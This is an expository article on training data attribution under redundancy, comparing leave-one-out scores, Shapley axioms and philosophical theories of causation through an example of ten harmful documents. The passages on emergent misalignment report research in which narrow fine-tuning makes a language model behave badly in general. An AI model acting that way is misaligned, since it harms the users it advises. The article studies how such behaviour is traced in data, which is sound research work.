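# Tracing AI outputs to training data when many examples would each have been enough

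## What it means to trace a model's output to its training data

Training data attribution scores training examples, or groups of them, by how responsible they are for something a machine-learning model does. A language model gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts its parameters, millions or billions of internal numbers, to fit a large body of text. The finished parameters don't show which text led to which behaviour, and attribution methods try to recover that connection. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) dates the simplest method to 1982, when the statisticians Cook and Weisberg described how to delete data points one at a time and measure how much the fitted model changes.

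Researchers now use attribution (also called "data valuation" or "influence analysis") to clean datasets, to work out what data are worth, and to investigate why a model does something harmful. Such investigations are difficult with large training sets, which contain many similar examples. Suppose a model picked up a bad habit from a hundred similar pages, any handful of which would have been enough. Removing any single page would have left the habit in place, even though the pages together caused it.

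An attribution method takes a trained model, its training data, and a behaviour expressed as a number. For a language model, that number is often the probability it gives to a particular text, but it can also be an error rate over a whole test. The method gives one score to each source, which can be a single word or word-piece (a token), one example, one author's works or an entire dataset. Most of the literature scores single examples, according to *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The size of a score represents the strength of the source's influence, and its sign is positive if the source reinforces the behaviour and negative if it works against it.

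*Small edits, large models* (2026) describes a small example. The researchers took a finished language model with one billion parameters and trained it a little further (fine-tuning) on 236 documents: 118 Wikipedia edits by animal advocates and 118 control texts. They then traced the model's predictions on 80 queries about animal welfare, using a method that gave each document a score. In all five runs, each with the documents in a different random order, the ten top-scoring documents were advocacy edits, though which edits made the top ten varied somewhat.

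### Removing one source and training again

A score means little without an experiment behind it, and the obvious experiment is to take the source away, train again and look at the difference. Let D be the full training set and S any part of it. The utility function v(S) is the strength of the behaviour in a model trained only on S. The leave-one-out effect of a source i is then

v(D) − v(D∖{i}),

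where D∖{i} means D without i. For a group of sources G the same subtraction gives v(D) − v(D∖G), the leave-group-out effect. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, call leave-one-out retraining the field's "conceptual gold standard", and most other methods either estimate it or define themselves against it.

The notation v(S) leaves much unstated. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) stress in *What is your data worth?* that the value of an example depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the training data. A document therefore has influence only relative to the other documents in the training set. This dependence on the other documents causes nearly all the difficulty with redundancy.

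Exact scoring also takes a lot of computation. Scoring n sources requires n + 1 training runs, and in practice many more, because the parameters start at random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. So v(S) is best read as an average over such runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of models needed to estimate one leave-one-out effect grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many models. *LoRIF* (2026) reports training 2,550 models for a direct measurement on only 50 examples, from a tiny training set of 1,024 text sequences. Nobody does this with a large commercial model. Shortcuts such as influence functions are therefore popular, which estimate without retraining how a small change in one example's weight would change the model's behaviour.

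### Ten documents, any three of which would do

Cost is a practical obstacle. A small imaginary case shows a worse one, which would remain if retraining were free and perfectly repeatable.

A training set contains ten harmful documents and many harmless ones. A model trained on a subset S shows some harmful behaviour, such as a readiness to give dangerous advice, if S contains at least three of the ten, and otherwise does not. So v(S) = 1 in the first case and v(S) = 0 in the second.

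Removing any one of the ten harmful documents leaves nine, which is more than the three needed to produce the behaviour. The behaviour is unchanged, so each document has a leave-one-out effect of 1 − 1 = 0. Removing all ten together eliminates the behaviour, an effect of 1 − 0 = 1. The individual effects therefore add up to 0, even though the ten documents jointly account for all of the behaviour. A cake recipe elsewhere in the training set also has a leave-one-out effect of 0, so the measure cannot distinguish the harmful documents from the recipe.

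The measured effect of each document depends heavily on the starting point. If the training set had held exactly three harmful documents, removing any one would have ended the behaviour. Each would have had an effect of 1, so the effects would have summed to 3, although removing all three together would also have had an effect of 1. If the training set instead started with two harmful documents, adding any one of the other eight would switch the behaviour on. Those eight effects would sum to 8, but adding all eight together would still have an effect of only 1. Summing individual effects can therefore undercount or overcount the effect of the same group of documents, depending on whether one removes or adds them.

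Something like this result is a theorem in simplified models of learning. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) considers data that fall into groups of interchangeable points, where the model learns as much from one point as from the whole group. If every group has at least two members, every point has a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) illustrates the same effect with eight points in four clusters of sizes three, two, two and one. Only the lone point gets a score above zero, a pattern the paper calls a redundancy bias.

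In real training, behaviours mostly come in degrees and harmful documents differ in potency, so a clean threshold like "three out of ten" is a simplification. Bai and Zhi acknowledge that none of their assumptions holds literally on real data. The ten documents are useful because everything about them is known, so any strange answer must come from the method rather than from a badly measured effect.

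### Four axioms

If leave-one-out effects can mislead, one needs some other standard for a good score. The usual standard comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something jointly should divide it. Here the players are the sources and the joint earnings are the behaviour. Write φᵢ(v) for the score of source i under the utility function v. The axioms are:

- Null player. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S that does not contain i, then φᵢ(v) = 0. A source that never changes the behaviour, whatever else is in the training set, scores nothing.
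- Symmetry. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v). Sources that could always stand in for each other score the same.
- Linearity. For two utility functions v and w and any numbers a and b, φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w). The score for a whole exam is the sum of the scores for its questions.
- Efficiency. The scores φᵢ(v) of all the sources add up to v(D) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. The whole effect of the data goes to the sources, with nothing left over and nothing counted twice.

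*From Points to Coalitions* (2025) states efficiency in this form. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) has only v(D) on the right-hand side, which is equivalent when a model without the data shows none of the behaviour. The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that satisfies all four axioms. It averages a source's contribution over all the orders in which the sources could be added.

The leave-one-out effect satisfies null player, symmetry and linearity. Hammoudeh and Lowd class it among the semivalues, the family of rules that satisfy all three. Ghorbani and Zou list the same conditions, with linearity in a simpler additive form, but mistakenly write that leave-one-out does not meet them. In the ten-document example, it gives all ten the same score and gives the harmless documents 0. It fails only efficiency, because its scores sum to 0 while the effect to be shared out is 1.

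Researchers disagree about whether that failure matters. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) reports that Kwon and Zou do not consider efficiency necessary, that Yan and Procaccia regard linearity as mainly a technical convenience, and that most people treat null player and symmetry as the two properties basic to fairness. According to Deng and colleagues, Kwon and Zou argue that the scores usually have no direct tie to money and that a ranking is enough for many tasks. Those are decent reasons when the task is to find mislabelled photographs, but they are weaker when it is to find where a behaviour came from, because scores that are all zero cannot be used to rank the examples.

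The null player axiom requires a source that never matters to score 0, but it also allows a source that often matters to score 0. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that a document had nothing to do with the output. That inference needs the converse of the axiom, which is not among the axioms, and the ten documents are a counterexample to it.

### Copies, paraphrases and a shared lesson

How often do real training sets contain stand-ins of this sort? The answer depends on what counts as one.

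Exact copies are the simplest kind of redundant example, and developers routinely delete them. Many pipelines remove repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. Slightly altered copies get past that filter and still affect the model much as exact ones do. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100-token sequences in books, ten times each, fine-tuned a model on the books, and then tried to tell from the model which sequences it had seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection scored 0.90 for ten exact copies, 0.87 when four tokens differed in each copy, and 0.59 when the sequence appeared once. In The Pile, a widely used training corpus, they found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences they examined also had at least one such near-copy.

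Paraphrases share a meaning but not much wording. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that reworded templates and pages with the same content survive even aggressive filtering. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming exercises, at least one of the 100 closest matches in a language model's training data had the same content.

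Whether a paraphrase works as a copy depends partly on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 English texts and their translations into Chinese, French and German, and compared their gradients, the directions in which training on each text would change the model's parameters. In weak models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated texts, but in stronger models they aligned. The same corpus is therefore more redundant for a more capable model, so an estimate of redundancy made on a small model may be too low for a large one.

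The loosest kind of redundancy is between different documents that teach the same trait, even if they share no topic or wording. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad examples makes it behave badly in general. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces the internal features behind this behaviour to web pages about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency, which a text-matching tool would not group together. The evidence that these pages can substitute for one another is thin, because fine-tuning on the human-written pages did not produce the misalignment, although fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did.

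In a removal experiment, an auditor can handle exact copies fairly easily by deleting a document and all its duplicates, then retraining the model. If the documents are not copies but the model could learn the same thing from each of them, the auditor first has to know which documents those are, which is close to the question attribution was supposed to answer.

### Redundancy and dilution

A tiny leave-one-out effect can also come from dilution, where every example adds a little and the full effect needs all of them. Under redundancy, part of the data would have been enough, because other examples would have produced the behaviour if a given one had been absent. The ten-document case becomes one of dilution if the strength of the behaviour equals the share of the ten documents present, so that v(S) = k/10 for k harmful documents. The two versions respond to removal as follows.

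| Harmful documents removed | Strength under redundancy (any three suffice) | Strength under dilution (each adds a tenth) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one document is enough to distinguish the two cases when there are ten documents, but probably not when there are a thousand, because each diluted effect shrinks to 0.001. If the strength of the behaviour varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an experimenter needs about 10,000 runs with the document, and as many without it, just to reduce the error of each average to the size of the effect. With fewer runs, the result looks like zero in both cases.

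More computing power would reveal the leave-one-out effects under dilution, where they are small but add up to the whole. It would not help under redundancy, because there the effects are zero. Removing larger and larger groups of examples distinguishes the two cases. Under dilution, the behaviour weakens in proportion to the number of examples removed, whereas under redundancy it stays steady until enough of them are gone and then collapses.

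Experiments that remove groups of examples show how hard small effects are to interpret. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) repeatedly retrained a small model that was learning mathematics, each time leaving out 1% of the data from one stretch of training. The typical change in held-out loss, the model's error on material kept out of training, was 44 times smaller for the last stretch than for the first. But the loss itself had fallen by a factor of about 600, so the effect rose from 0.08% to about 1.1% of the remaining loss. Effects of that size are consistent with both dilution and partial redundancy. Real corpora presumably contain both, with a few thousand near-interchangeable pages on one subject and a long tail of text in which each page adds a little.

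### What the score is for

The uses of attribution that Heo and colleagues list include selecting training data, understanding what kinds of data help a model, and paying the people who supply data. For harmful behaviour, the corresponding tasks are choosing what data to remove, explaining where the behaviour came from, and dividing the blame. The ten documents suggest that these tasks need more than one score, though people often use a single score for all of them.

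One purpose of tracing is to decide how to pay people for their data. Ghorbani and Zou imagine a thousand patients whose records train a model to diagnose heart disease, and ask how to compensate each patient. Suppose the ten documents were useful instead of harmful, and each had a different author. The ten authors would deserve equal pay for equal work, so the axioms of symmetry and efficiency are directly relevant, and a leave-one-out scheme that pays all ten nothing is absurd.

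Equal shares don't help someone who wants to end the behaviour. That person needs to know that at least eight documents must be removed, which no single document's score shows. The scores also change as documents are removed, and after seven removals the leave-one-out effect of each remaining document jumps from 0 to 1. Brajovic and colleagues found the same instability in choosing which data to keep. The best 5% of a dataset may not lie inside the best 10%, so no fixed ranking works for every selection size. In a ten-class test by Bai and Zhi, selecting the ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 classes on average, while a procedure that re-evaluated the candidates after each pick covered 9.7. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) makes the general point that being equitable does not make a score good for selecting data.

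Explaining an output means giving an account of what happened in the training of one particular model, and a score can be excellent for choosing what to remove but contribute little to that account. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) filtered harmful fine-tuning examples by attribution score, retrained, and found that they could strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment considerably. But a black-box rating of how harmful each example was, which involves no tracing, also picked out consequential examples and so is a good guide to what to delete. The attribution scores did work best on the model that produced them, which suggests that they capture something about that model's own history. For the ten documents, an accurate explanation would be that any three of them were enough, which ten separate scores cannot express.

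All three uses assume that only a small share of the training data is responsible for an output. In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) point out that this assumption is implicit in the "data attribution hypothesis", the belief that one can trace a specific behaviour to a specific set of training examples. They drop the assumption and measure how densely the training data cluster around a given question, rather than looking for the responsible examples. To do this, they use a numerical map on which texts of similar meaning lie close together.

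The evidence for the idea is uneven. The researchers planted paraphrases of 1,000 exam questions in the fine-tuning data of a seven-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on those questions rose with the number of paraphrases, rose further with an exact copy, and followed the measured density. On an ordinary pretraining corpus of about 3.5 billion text segments, the relation was weak. Texts with close neighbours in the corpus were slightly easier for the model to predict, but a density estimate based on a random sample of the corpus gave the opposite result. The work therefore gives a reason to doubt the small-set assumption but doesn't show how often it fails. Even if the assumption is true, leave-one-out scores can still miss the documents responsible for an output. Ten documents are a very small set in a corpus of billions, but if any one of them would have been enough, each scores zero because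 removing it alone changes nothing.

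## Theories of causation when several causes would each have been enough

The leave-one-out effect is a numerical version of the but-for test, a legal rule that counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Lawyers and philosophers have long known that the test fails when several causes would each have been enough. They have proposed repairs, which give different answers for the ten documents, any three of which would have produced the behaviour. Depending on the theory, the behaviour has no cause among the documents, or ten causes, or 45.

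### Two shooters and no cause

David Lewis turned the but-for idea into a general theory in a 1973 paper, *Causation*. He defined an event e as causally dependent on an event c if both occur and e would not have occurred without c. On his theory, c is a cause of e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e. So c can cause e through an intermediate event even if e does not depend on c directly.

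Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, describes two assassins whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at exactly the same moment. Let A₁ and A₂ stand for the shots and V for the death, each with the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Then V = A₁ ∨ A₂, where ∨ means "or". Setting either A₁ or A₂ alone to 0 leaves V at 1, because the other bullet still hits. The death also does not depend on either bullet's flight or on either wound, so no chain of dependence connects either shot to the death. A theory that requires dependence, whether direct or through a chain, therefore counts neither shot as a cause.

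Lewis did not think symmetrical cases like this refuted his theory, because he had no firm opinions about them that a theory would need to match. His position is easier to accept when such cases are rare, as with two assassins firing at the same instant, than for training data, where near-copies are common.

One possible solution is to describe the outcome in more detail. A death from two bullets differs slightly from the death that one bullet would have caused, so perhaps that exact death did depend on each shot. Lewis's later theory, from 2000, develops a related idea. It counts c as a cause of e if changes in whether, when or how c occurs would bring enough changes in whether, when or how e occurs. The theory compares "alterations" of an event. Goh (2020) explains these as versions of the event, or of a similar one, described so narrowly that changing any detail would make a different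 event.

For a language model, this would mean that a harmful document can be a cause even if deleting it leaves the dangerous advice in place, because the wording would probably change a little. But deleting the cake recipe would probably change the wording too. Using the finer description therefore changes the result from no causes to nearly as many causes as there are documents, unless someone decides how large a change has to be to count.

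### Overdetermination and preemption

The two assassins are equally good candidates for the cause, so their case is one of symmetric overdetermination. In preemption, one cause brings about the outcome before a backup can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, but Suzy's rock gets there first. On the but-for test, Suzy's throw is not a cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, but almost everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

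Lewis's chains solve some cases of this kind. If Suzy's throw makes Billy put his rock down, there is a moment when only her rock can still break the bottle. The shattering depends on her rock being in flight at that moment, and the flight depends on her throw. But if both rocks are already in the air, there is no such moment, so no chain links her throw to the shattering.

Halpern (2015) points out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that a model with only the two throws and the bottle cannot distinguish Suzy from Billy. Its equation is the assassins' equation with different names. The asymmetry appears only when the model adds two variables, SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and BH for Billy's rock hitting it. BH is 1 only if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.

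The utility function v(S) has the same limitation, since it relates the documents in the training set to the strength of the final behaviour and leaves out what happened during training. All ten harmful documents may have kept pushing the model in the same direction until training finished, like the two bullets. Or the first three used in training may have already established the behaviour, so that the other seven changed nothing, like Billy's rock. Both histories are compatible with the same v(S), so no score computed from v(S) alone can distinguish them.

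Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, suggests a default for such situations, the "principle of presumption". Roughly, we should treat a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. An auditor who knows only v(S) would then treat all ten documents as contributors until the training history shows otherwise.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

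Another group of theories treats a cause as something that was enough for the effect in combination with other conditions. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that causes are typically INUS conditions, meaning insufficient but necessary parts of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit burns a house down only if there is flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Together these three conditions are sufficient for a fire, but without the short circuit the other two would not be. The combination is not necessary for a fire, because an arsonist could also have started one.

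Each harmful document fits this description. It is insufficient alone but necessary to a group of three, and that group is sufficient but unnecessary because other groups among the ten documents would also be enough. Mackie's full account still does not make the document a cause, because it also requires that no sufficient combination without the candidate was present on the occasion. For any one of the ten documents, 84 groups of three leave it out.

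The legal scholar Richard Wright dropped that requirement when he developed the NESS test in the 1980s. Under NESS, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. For direct causes, Beckers requires that the candidate and the effect both occurred, that the candidate belongs to a set of actual conditions sufficient for the effect, and that the set would not be sufficient without it. Each assassin's shot passes because it forms a sufficient set by itself.

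Under NESS, a document is a cause if it belongs to a minimal sufficient set, meaning a set that produces the behaviour but would not if any member were dropped. Any three of the ten harmful documents form such a set, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 of them. Each harmful document belongs to 36 of these sets, and the cake recipe belongs to none. NESS therefore classifies all ten harmful documents as causes and excludes the recipe, whereas leave-one-out effects cannot distinguish them.

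Mackie explained sufficiency through regularities, which can also hold between events that merely occur together. In an example he discussed, factory hooters sound in Manchester and workers in London go home soon afterwards. The hooters can belong to a set of conditions that such departures regularly follow, but they don't cause the departures. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) defines sufficiency through interventions instead. In the stricter versions of the definition, a set is sufficient if fixing its members at their values brings about the effect whatever happens to the variables outside the set. This approach suits training data well because v(S) already describes an intervention, training on S alone. If the corpus also held documents that could counteract the harmful ones, such as examples of refusing to give dangerous advice, a sufficient set would have to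 include the absence of those documents.

NESS also has counterexamples. In one from Dyrkolbotn, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Any set that includes Julie's dose is sufficient without Jane's, and any set that leaves out Julie's dose is insufficient even with Jane's. Under NESS, Jane is therefore not a cause of Bob's death, although he died of poison and she gave him some of it. This result seems even less plausible if Jane gave him 99% of a lethal dose.

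A defender of NESS can reply by counting in smaller units, as Wright did for polluters of a stream. Jane's half dose and half of Julie's dose form a sufficient set, and Jane's half is necessary to it. This works, but the answer then depends on the units. Suppose one long page contains as much harmful material as three ordinary pages, and the only other harmful page is an ordinary one. If the units are pages, the ordinary page is not a cause, because the long one is enough by itself. If the units are paragraphs, paragraphs from both pages belong to minimal sufficient sets.

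A different problem arises when NESS causes form chains. Suppose the first of two assassins could shoot the victim, who would then collapse and avoid the second assassin's bullet. The first assassin holds fire, and the second kills the victim. Beckers shows that each link in the following chain passes the NESS test: the first assassin does not shoot, so the first bullet does not hit, so the second bullet does hit, so the victim dies. Chaining these links leads to the absurd result that the first assassin's failure to shoot caused the death.

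His "Counterfactual NESS" also requires that some alternative to the candidate cause would not have caused the outcome along the same path or part of it. Shooting would have killed the victim along part of that path, so failing to shoot no longer counts as a cause. The ten documents do not raise this problem as long as the causal model has no variables between the documents and the behaviour.

### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

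Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but applied it under altered circumstances. One writes down the variables, the equations connecting them and the values they actually had. A set of events X is then a cause of an outcome if:

- X and the outcome both happened;
- under some permitted circumstances, the outcome would not have happened had X been different;
- no smaller part of X meets these conditions.

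The three main versions of the definition differ in which circumstances they permit. The 2001 version lets other variables take values they did not actually have, subject to some restrictions. If one assassin had not fired, the death would have depended on the other's shot, so each shot is a cause. The 2005 version tightened the restrictions after a counterexample in which the 2001 version counted loading an unused gun as a cause of death. In that case, one person loads a second person's gun, but the second never fires, and a third shoots the prisoner dead.

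Under both versions, each harmful document is a cause, because the behaviour would have depended on it if seven of the other nine had been absent. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives a definition modelled on NESS and conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition.

Supposing things that did not happen can still produce odd results. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the 17 voters for A are causes of the victory and the 2 voters for B are not. But Halpern explains that if a third candidate is added who receives no votes, the two B voters also become causes of A's win. Had eight of A's supporters voted for the third candidate, A would have led that candidate by only 9 to 8, and a B voter switching to the third candidate would have made a tie. It would then have mattered that B's voters stayed with B. This problem does not arise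 for the ten documents, because the only alternative for each is to be absent.

Halpern's 2015 modification is stricter because it lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because if we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle doesn't break when Suzy doesn't throw. Billy's throw is not a cause, because it makes no difference to the bottle whichever variables we hold fixed.

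Under this definition, neither assassin's shot is a cause by itself, but the two shots together are a cause, and each is part of that cause. Halpern considers it an advantage that the definition distinguishes such cases from those in which both events are necessary. For example, lightning and an arsonist's dropped match are each a cause of a forest fire if both were needed to start it, but only the pair is a cause if either would have been enough. Halpern later suggested that what people ordinarily call a cause is "part of a cause" in the definition's terms, which brings the results closer to those of NESS.

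For the ten documents, the causes are the minimal deletion sets, meaning sets whose removal ends the behaviour when removing only part of the set would not. At least eight documents must be removed to end the behaviour, so every set of eight is a cause, and there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 such sets. The full set of ten is not a cause, because removing eight is already enough. This is awkward, because most people's first answer would probably be "the ten documents together".

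The 2015 definition differs from NESS in how it treats the rest of the data. Beckers proves that the definition is equivalent to a NESS test with a weaker notion of sufficiency, in which everything outside the set stays as it was unless the set affects it. Under the stronger notion, three documents form a sufficient set on their own, and each is necessary to it. Under the weaker one, the other seven documents stay in place, so removing any of the three does not change the output.

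Under the 2015 definition, what counts as a cause also depends on how much of the mechanism the model includes. Halpern adds variables to the forest fire model that record whether the fire started from the match alone, the lightning alone or both together. It started from both, so the first two variables are 0. If they are held at 0, removing the lightning now prevents the fire, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself.

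We can do the same with the documents by adding one variable for each combination of three or more that could have produced the behaviour. Only the variable for all ten is 1. If the others are held at 0, removing any one document ends the behaviour, so each of the ten is a separate cause. Halpern considers this sensitivity to the choice of variables a feature, because someone who includes the extra variables is interested in how the outcome came about. It is less welcome in an audit, where two people could agree on the result of every possible retraining and still disagree about the causes because one of them described the inside of the model in more detail.

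### The gang leader and the obedient gang

Rosenberg and Glymour raise a sharper objection to the 2015 definition in *Actual Causality*, their review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name. In their example, a gang leader orders an obedient gang to join in murdering an enemy, and the leader and gang all shoot him at the same time. Any one shot would have been enough to kill him. With one henchman, the equations are ED = GS ∨ HS and HS = GS, meaning that the enemy dies if the leader or the henchman shoots, and the henchman shoots exactly when the leader does.

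If the leader had not shot, the henchman would not have shot either, and the victim would have lived. The leader's shot is therefore a but-for cause. The henchman's shot is not, because the leader's bullet would still have killed the victim. The henchman's shot is not part of a cause either, because the pair of shots includes the leader's, which is a cause by itself. On this analysis, only the leader caused the death, a result that Rosenberg and Glymour call "morally intolerable". The problem remains even if the henchman would only probably obey, since the probability that the henchman's shot was a cause is still zero.

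Halpern accepts the verdict. His critics concede that it has some merit in engineering, since if one stuck component makes another stick, the repair is to replace the first. He also explored adding judgements about which circumstances are normal to the definition, but Rosenberg and Glymour argue that these additions either fail to count the henchman as a cause or give no clear answer, and that with some of them the definition no longer gives the right verdict on Suzy and Billy.

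Another reply is to add variables recording which shots killed the victim. These would make the henchman's shot a cause, as they did for the lightning, but the answer would again depend on the modeller. Beckers instead changes the definition. His preferred version requires a set to be sufficient for the effect even when there is interference with variables outside both the set and the path to the effect. It makes the henchman's shot a cause without extra variables.

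Training data can have the same structure as the gang example. Suppose nine of ten harmful pages are rewrites of the tenth and would not exist without it, and any one of the ten is enough to produce the behaviour. If the causal model includes how the pages came to exist, the original is the only cause under the 2015 definition. But deleting the original from the finished dataset would not remove the behaviour, because the rewrites would still be there. A retraining experiment includes or excludes each page separately, so the rewrites no longer depend on the original and all ten pages have the same causal status again. Asking whether the behaviour would exist if nobody had written a page can therefore give a different answer from asking whether it would exist if the developer had left that page out.

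Sets of rewrites are sometimes causes too. If the behaviour requires three pages, the original is still a cause by itself, and so is every set of eight rewrites, because removing eight leaves only two pages, the original and one rewrite.

### Dependence, production and the group

Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) argues instead that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Dependence is the but-for relation, while in production one event helps to generate another through a connected process. The two usually occur together, but each can occur without the other. If an escort pilot shoots down an enemy fighter that would have destroyed a bomber, the bombing depends on the escort, even though the escort plays no part in the process running from the bomber to the target. In the case of the simultaneous assassins, each bullet helps to produce the death, but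 the death depends on neither.

On this view, a leave-one-out effect of zero shows only that the behaviour does not depend on the document removed. All ten documents may still have helped to produce the behaviour by moving the model's parameters towards it. Dependence without production is also possible. Suppose an unrelated page causes a filter to discard another page that would have corrected the behaviour. The behaviour would not have appeared without the unrelated page, although training on that page did not help to produce it.

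Production seems closer to what people want to know about a particular model's history, but it is hard to apply. Every training document, including the cake recipe, changes some parameters, and the finished model uses those parameters whenever it gives dangerous advice. Someone still has to determine which changes produced the behaviour. Hall's distinction explains how a document can contribute to a behaviour even when removing it would have no effect, but it does not provide a way to measure that contribution.

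Philosophers also disagree about whether overdetermining causes act individually or only as a group. Jonathan Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes* (2003), argues that when two rocks shatter a window at once, each throw is a cause. One argument for this view is that each rock strikes the window just as it would have alone. Another is that if neither rock caused anything, it is hard to see how the pair could have. The argument for a collective cause is that the window would still have shattered if either rock had been missing, but not if both had been.

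The collective view is harder to state when there are more than two causes, because it requires specifying which group is the cause. For the ten documents there are at least three candidates: all ten, which is the natural answer; any eight, because removing them ends the behaviour; and any three, because they would have been enough to produce it. The individual view avoids this choice by calling every document a cause, but it omits the interesting feature of the case, that no single document was necessary.

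Philosophers also speak of overdetermination when a baseball and the atoms composing it both break a window, though a ball and its atoms are not independent in the way that two throwers are. In *Overdetermination Underdetermined* (2016), Sara Bernstein argues that pointing out such differences removes very little of the need for explanation. Datasets are layered in the same way, with paragraphs inside pages and pages inside collections. If an auditor finds that a page and one of its paragraphs would each have been enough, that is not evidence of two independent sources.

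### Degrees of responsibility

All these theories sort events into causes and non-causes, and some also distinguish parts of causes. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* instead gives each event a degree of responsibility for the outcome. The degree is 0 if the event is not a cause. Otherwise it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event.

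Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the winner gets six votes to five, each vote for the winner is decisive, so those six voters have responsibility 1 and the other five have responsibility 0. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure captures, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

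For the ten documents, k is 7, because seven others must be removed before any one of them matters, and each document's responsibility is 1/8. These scores sum to 1.25 instead of 1, so they violate the efficiency axiom and aren't shares of the blame. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1.

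Responsibility measures how far the outcome is from depending on a document. In *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, Bertossi (2026) proves that removing a component from a minimal diagnosis (a set of suspected faults with none superfluous) leaves exactly the other changes that would make the outcome depend on that component. The result carries over to deletion. If a minimal deletion set has eight documents, taking one out of the set leaves the seven that must be deleted before the outcome depends on that one. A responsibility of 1/8 therefore means that the smallest minimal deletion set containing the document has eight members, but it doesn't identify which eight.

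The numbers change quickly as the number of harmful documents grows, even if any three are still enough.

| Harmful documents | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal deletion sets | Responsibility of each document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 (one document each) | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 (two documents each) | 1/2 |
| 10 | 120 | 45 (eight documents each) | 1/8 |
| 1,000 | 166,167,000 | 499,500 (998 documents each) | 1/998 |

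When the documents are interchangeable, a formula counts the sets, so nobody needs to list them. Real documents differ, and searching for the sets then takes a lot of computation. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first procedure guaranteed to find every cause under the 2015 definition, and shows that it is practical on randomly generated models with up to 15 variables. That range covers the ten documents but not a training corpus.

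The measure also has a weakness when documents are unequal, because it counts how many changes are necessary and ignores how much each document contributes. Suppose one of the ten documents can produce the behaviour alone, while at least three of the other nine are needed to produce it without that one. The stronger document matters only once seven of the nine are removed. An ordinary document matters only once the stronger one and six of the other eight are removed, which is also seven. All ten therefore have a responsibility of 1/8, even though only one was sufficient by itself.

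A low score can also reflect ignorance instead of redundancy. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame for an action as the action's expected responsibility, given what the agent knew beforehand. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which, the shooter with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A developer who knows that exactly one of ten documents teaches a behaviour, but not which, would likewise assign 1/10 to each. This is close to the 1/8 that each document gets when any three of the ten are enough, but the remedies differ. Deleting the one document that teaches the behaviour ends it, while deleting seven of the ten redundant documents changes nothing.

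## Experiments that delete one source and compare the outputs

The example of the ten documents stipulates what every deletion does. With a real model, someone has to delete a source and compare the outputs. Dai and Gifford (2026) did this in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, using image generators with training sets of up to 162,770 images. They found that the more images a model learns from, the less any single deletion changes the pictures it generates. They call this attribution decay, and conclude that many generated pictures can't be attributed to any single source. The measurements are mostly convincing, but the conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the same test would show no effect from deleting any one of the ten harmful documents, even though each would have been enough on its own.

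### Switching off the parts that saw a source

A diffusion model makes a picture from random noise over many steps. At each step, it predicts what the picture would look like without the noise and moves part of the way toward that prediction. Testing thousands of sources by deleting each one in turn and retraining the model would take thousands of training runs.

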